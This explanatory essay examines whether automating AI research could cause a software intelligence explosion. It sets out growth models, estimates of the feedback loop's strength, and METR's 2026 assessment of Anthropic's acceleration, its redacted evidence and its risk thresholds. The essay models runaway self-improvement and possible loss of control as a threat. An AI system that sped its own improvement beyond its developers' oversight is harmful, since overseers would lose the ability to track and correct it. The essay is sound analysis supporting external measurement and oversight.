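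Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this comparison for a future in which AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips stays fixed. In their toy model, a single AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If the next doubling requires four papers, the two AIs also finish it in two months, and growth is exponential. If it requires three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it requires six, they need three months, and progress slows.

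Eth and Davidson summarise this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. To double software once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the last. The AI workforce is twice as large each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

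| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 480 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 100 days |
| 1 | The same | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 14 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 7.5 days |

Progress keeps accelerating on its own when r is above 1. When r is below 1, progress can still be fast for a while. With r at 0.7, for example, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

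We can estimate r from past human research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of published authors and found a median of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to roughly 1 to 4 for language models, because these estimates leave out improvements made after training and entirely new capabilities.

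All of those gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, which may have produced some of them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't keep running more or larger experiments. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 and put the chance of a self-sustaining explosion at 30% to 60%, provided that people don't step in to slow it down. The adjustments in both directions are judgments rather than measurements, and they are large enough to move r across the threshold.

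### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use a similar condition to assess today's laboratories, where people still direct the research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in staff or computing power, if

return to research × research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

with efficiency and effort on logarithmic scales. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which makes it a close relative of r. The researchers assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

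The researchers compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear uplift from AI. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

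This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency we use. In the next table, we still assume that research effort triples every year.

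| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

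Naam is more confident that the loop is weak, and argues that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures can produce a gap of that size. If staff account for only a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift amounts to about 3% per ECI point, about a fifth of what is needed. If the uplift was only twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop is more than ten times too weak. The disagreement depends largely on the true uplift and on how far computing power limits what faster staff can achieve, neither of which anyone outside the laboratories has measured well.

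All of this is consistent with Eth and Davidson, whose r describes a laboratory that no longer needs human researchers. Uplift is limited because people still do the tasks that slow everything else down, and today's loop could be weak for the same reason. Eth and Davidson disagree with Naam about what happens after AI takes over those tasks. Naam expects diminishing returns to continue, and doubts that even autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

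### What each side should see next

If Eth and Davidson are right, software efficiency should double faster as AI approaches full automation of research. They suggest the doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two, and then keep falling if r is above 1. They want companies to measure software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders. They also propose that developers agree not to exceed some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times, without strong safeguards.

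In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Naam also expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and superhuman performance where a computer can check the answers. But if he is right, agents should keep needing help with real research, and each gain should take more computing power and money. His view would be hard to defend if the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks rose from minutes to days while algorithmic efficiency grew faster than the resources devoted to it. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

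A short burst of progress would fit either view. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The agent may make the easy improvements quickly, as the robot would pick the low apples, and then slow down. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect agent can only double its speed. To tell the two views apart, an observer would have to see whether the gains spread to parts of the research with more room for improvement.

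Cunningham and colleagues' threshold allows a more direct test. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point above Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Present methods cannot reliably detect an effect that small. The interval for the new developers in METR's latest trial was 24 percentage points wide, and ECI scores are uncertain by several points. Comparing models ten points apart would be more realistic, because research productivity would have to rise more than fourfold to meet the threshold.

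The most informative evidence would come from a laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the same pace or faster, Eth and Davidson's loop would look much more plausible. If it slowed down, computing power was probably the bottleneck. A company could also test this by randomly varying how much staff and computing power its teams get. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. They also want laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on the share that goes to AI agents.

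## A case worked through: Anthropic's models, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine much of the evidence that laboratories usually keep private. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how fast the company was improving its models and why, and it published the results on November 5. By then Anthropic had given several estimates of its own, and METR had already criticised the evidence in one of the company's risk reports.

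### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers its unreleased models. Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company, whereas Anthropic's follows only its own models. The AECI can therefore rise faster just because Anthropic is catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without Anthropic's private scores, and a developer that runs its own index might, without meaning to, favour the benchmarks it works hardest on.

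The first striking estimates came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's fits for models up to Claude Mythos Preview gave acceleration factors of 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading of that claim, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping all its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

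### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model was little help in judging the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. For example, if none of 15 randomly chosen researchers thought a model could do their job, as many as 18% of all the company's researchers could still think so, at the usual 95% confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

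METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed research up substantially before then. A company that watches only for full automation could miss the whole early part of an acceleration.

Anthropic also relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey, internal tests of AI research ability, and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

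METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is useful evidence about a model with many outside users, but it would mean very little for a model that only its developer uses.

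### Anthropic's estimates from August onwards

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe this assistance had doubled the pace.

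Later estimates appeared in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. The late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, according to Zvi.

### What METR had access to

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report. Zvi reproduces much of METR's summary and its description of the data. METR received AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and past figures for algorithmic efficiency and training compute. It also saw staff numbers, surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and documents about research AI had done on its own.

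METR's staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand to leave particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, doing some of the analysis and commenting on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration, which made them extremely useful, but their involvement also means that METR did not carry out the investigation entirely on its own.

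### Two estimates with different meanings

METR's narrower estimate, based on benchmark scores, was that Anthropic's models had gained AECI points at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

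METR's broader estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, including the interviews and the confidential data. Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also covers doubts about whether the scores measure the right thing. It is not itself a confidence interval, and the team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

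| When | Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's AECI fits, up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Below 2 |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before November 5 | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| November 5 | METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| November 5 | METR, from all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

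The last four rows are successive estimates of much the same change, made using different models and different evidence, so they do not show progress speeding up from 1.5 to 2 in six weeks. According to Infobae, METR says its 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### Why faster growth in computing power is not the cause

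Anthropic was using more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, but that alone would not make the trend steeper. Suppose capability rises by a fixed number of points whenever training compute triples. If compute triples every year, it adds the same number of points every year, and it would add twice as many only if it began to grow ninefold a year. METR had the company's compute figures for many kinds of training, and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

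This was METR's firmest statement about causes. Someone with the figures can check it fairly directly, unlike a claim about how much AI has helped.

It does not resolve an objection by Toby Ord, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress became only about 1.4 times as fast. Both METR's claim about compute and Ord's claim about Mythos could be right, because a company's total compute can grow smoothly while it uses an unusually large share on one model.

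We can roughly reproduce Ord's figure from Anthropic's steepest fit, in which the index rose at 67.4 points a year for the two months before Mythos. At that rate the index gained about 11 points in two months. It would have gained fewer than 3 at the old pace of 15.7 points a year, so Mythos added about 8.6 extra points. A year at 1.9 times the old pace adds about 30 points. Subtracting the extra 8.6 leaves about 21, or 1.35 times the old pace. We therefore get a figure near 1.4 only if we treat almost everything unusual about Mythos as a one-off. If part of the jump came from better research, the factor is between 1.4 and 1.9.

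Even Ord's reading implies a considerable acceleration, one just below the confidence interval for the AECI and near the bottom of METR's broader range.

### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Its best estimate is about 80%, which it considers very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. Using AI would then multiply the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

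The evidence that METR could publish for this figure is rather thin. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. She adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If so, the timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because those other causes would have produced much of it.

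Progress stayed fast through 2026, and AI assistance may be part of the reason. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. One researcher said the company had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". An assistant could plausibly speed up research this way without directing it, since people can try out ideas they would not otherwise have had time to test. METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index supports this expectation, as Claude's share of leading roles rose from almost nothing to a quarter by August.

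METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell what caused those changes.

### Twelve times as productive?

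Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in October estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason for caution.

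But a twelvefold gain for staff could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Under the rule described earlier, where staff account for a third of research effort and computing power for most of the rest, making staff twelve times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 2.3, the cube root of 12. If staff exaggerated their gain by a factor of two, the multiple is still 1.8. The poll answers therefore fit METR's conclusion, but a wide range of other answers would fit it too.

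The amount of code is a more objective starting point. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put this figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

If research output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do, it rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. This assumes that each line of new code is as useful as a line of the old. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Kwa assumes equal quality and verbosity, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate also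 concerns researchers' output, so the company's progress could have sped up less.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration

Much of the case for a lasting change, rather than a single jump at Mythos, comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express names three of them: Model 2, which finished training in July 2026; Model 3, in August and September; and Model 4, in September and October.

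Unreleased models also make it harder to choose the dates, because a fair comparison has to date every model by the same event. Suppose a company releases each model three months after training it. In October 2025 it releases a model that scores 150, and in October 2026 it finishes training one that scores 172. The first model finished training in July 2025, so the 22-point gain took 15 months, which is 17.6 points a year. Counting from the first model's release date instead would give 22 points a year and make progress look 25% faster than it was.

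METR tested its estimate by changing the statistical method, swapping benchmarks and leaving out certain models. Rodriguez says nearly every version still gave a factor of about two. One strange score is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but these tests are less likely to reveal an error that affects most of the benchmarks in the same way.

One such error could come from the kind of task the AECI measures. Its tasks are easy to check, and progress in planning a research programme or judging a doubtful result could have sped up much less. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

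The scores could also understate the gains. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed that scores in mathematics have not risen much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. We would expect this from benchmarks near saturation.

METR suspects that growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which could also affect this comparison. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the measured pace, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The company would still have sped up compared with its recent past, but part of the change would be a return to its normal pace.

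### Most of the strongest evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

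The redacted evidence affects how much weight Ord's objection deserves. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Rodriguez cites, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence and that the benchmark scores were just the part it could publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. If so, METR's conclusion could still hold even if the AECI supports only a factor of 1.4. But readers can't examine the redacted evidence, and METR concedes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

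We therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power made one unlikely. That makes its conclusion more convincing than if it had found what it predicted. METR also takes no payment for its evaluations. But it does accept free model use from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and its future work depends on their willingness to give it access.

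It is hard to tell whether Anthropic stood to gain from reporting rapid progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors, but evidence of a possible loss of control might bring regulation. These motives don't show that the data are wrong, but they are reasons to want a second evaluator with the same access.

### How the public index could stay steady

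While Anthropic's index bent upwards, the public ECI kept rising by about 14 points a year. At first sight the two results conflict. Epoch AI's September figures for released models show how both can hold:

| | June 2024 | Late 2025 | June 2026 | First pace, points a year | Second pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 14 | 21 |
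| Best of any company | 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 17 | 15 |

Anthropic held the record in June 2024, fell about five points behind by the end of 2025, and held it again in June 2026. Its rate of improvement rose by about half, while the record rose at much the same rate throughout. Over the two years, Anthropic's score and the record rose by exactly the same number of points.

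These figures are too uncertain to confirm METR's estimate. If the scores of Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 each have a 90% interval of three points either side, Anthropic's second pace could be anywhere from 14 to 29 points a year. That range includes both no change and a doubling. But the table does support one alternative METR considered, that Anthropic was partly catching up. METR also suggested that Anthropic's models might have been less tuned to the tests than rivals' models. If Anthropic later tuned its models more, their scores would rise faster than their abilities.

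Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result more fully using public data. According to Rodriguez, he had expected to cast doubt on the result but became convinced it was right.

Catching up can explain a company's faster pace only until it reaches the leader. Models 2, 3 and 4 came after Anthropic had regained the lead, and Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. If the company releases models of that strength and keeps gaining at the faster rate, public scores will have to start rising faster too. The best public score in mid-November, 173, was above the old trend but still within its prediction interval. The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers public models, so it can't settle what the unreleased ones show.

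The steady public index is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration at Anthropic, though it is better evidence that the whole industry had not doubled its pace by September.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Alongside the main assessment, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August risk report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". That threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. METR read both a private version of the risk report and the public one, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

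Anthropic had written in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez says METR got 1.97 when it used the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was literally correct, but readers could not have known from it that the estimate was so close to 2. With an interval as wide as the one METR later published for the AECI, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be close to even.

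METR's best estimates do not clearly meet the full condition either. Under the July policy, the pace must be double both Anthropic's best earlier pace and the pace it would achieve without significant AI help. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. At the same 80% share, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7-fold for AI alone to double the pace. That is within METR's broader range but well above its central estimate.

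Ajeya Cotra of METR, by contrast, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on the assessment and the company's policy, according to Zvi. The policy gives her view some support because it also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. METR found that further acceleration was a significant risk, which makes such an expectation reasonable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, responded the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his view, revealing what drove the acceleration would have given away commercially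 sensitive information and helped other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR.

This is a serious argument for withholding the details of training methods, but a less persuasive one for withholding results that show how large the acceleration was and reveal little about how to achieve it, such as an index with unlabelled models. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the decision. He promised that within weeks it would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, its position relative to the policy, and new safety and security measures.

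Later in November, Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it had met the threshold. Rodriguez notes that the company did not say what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.
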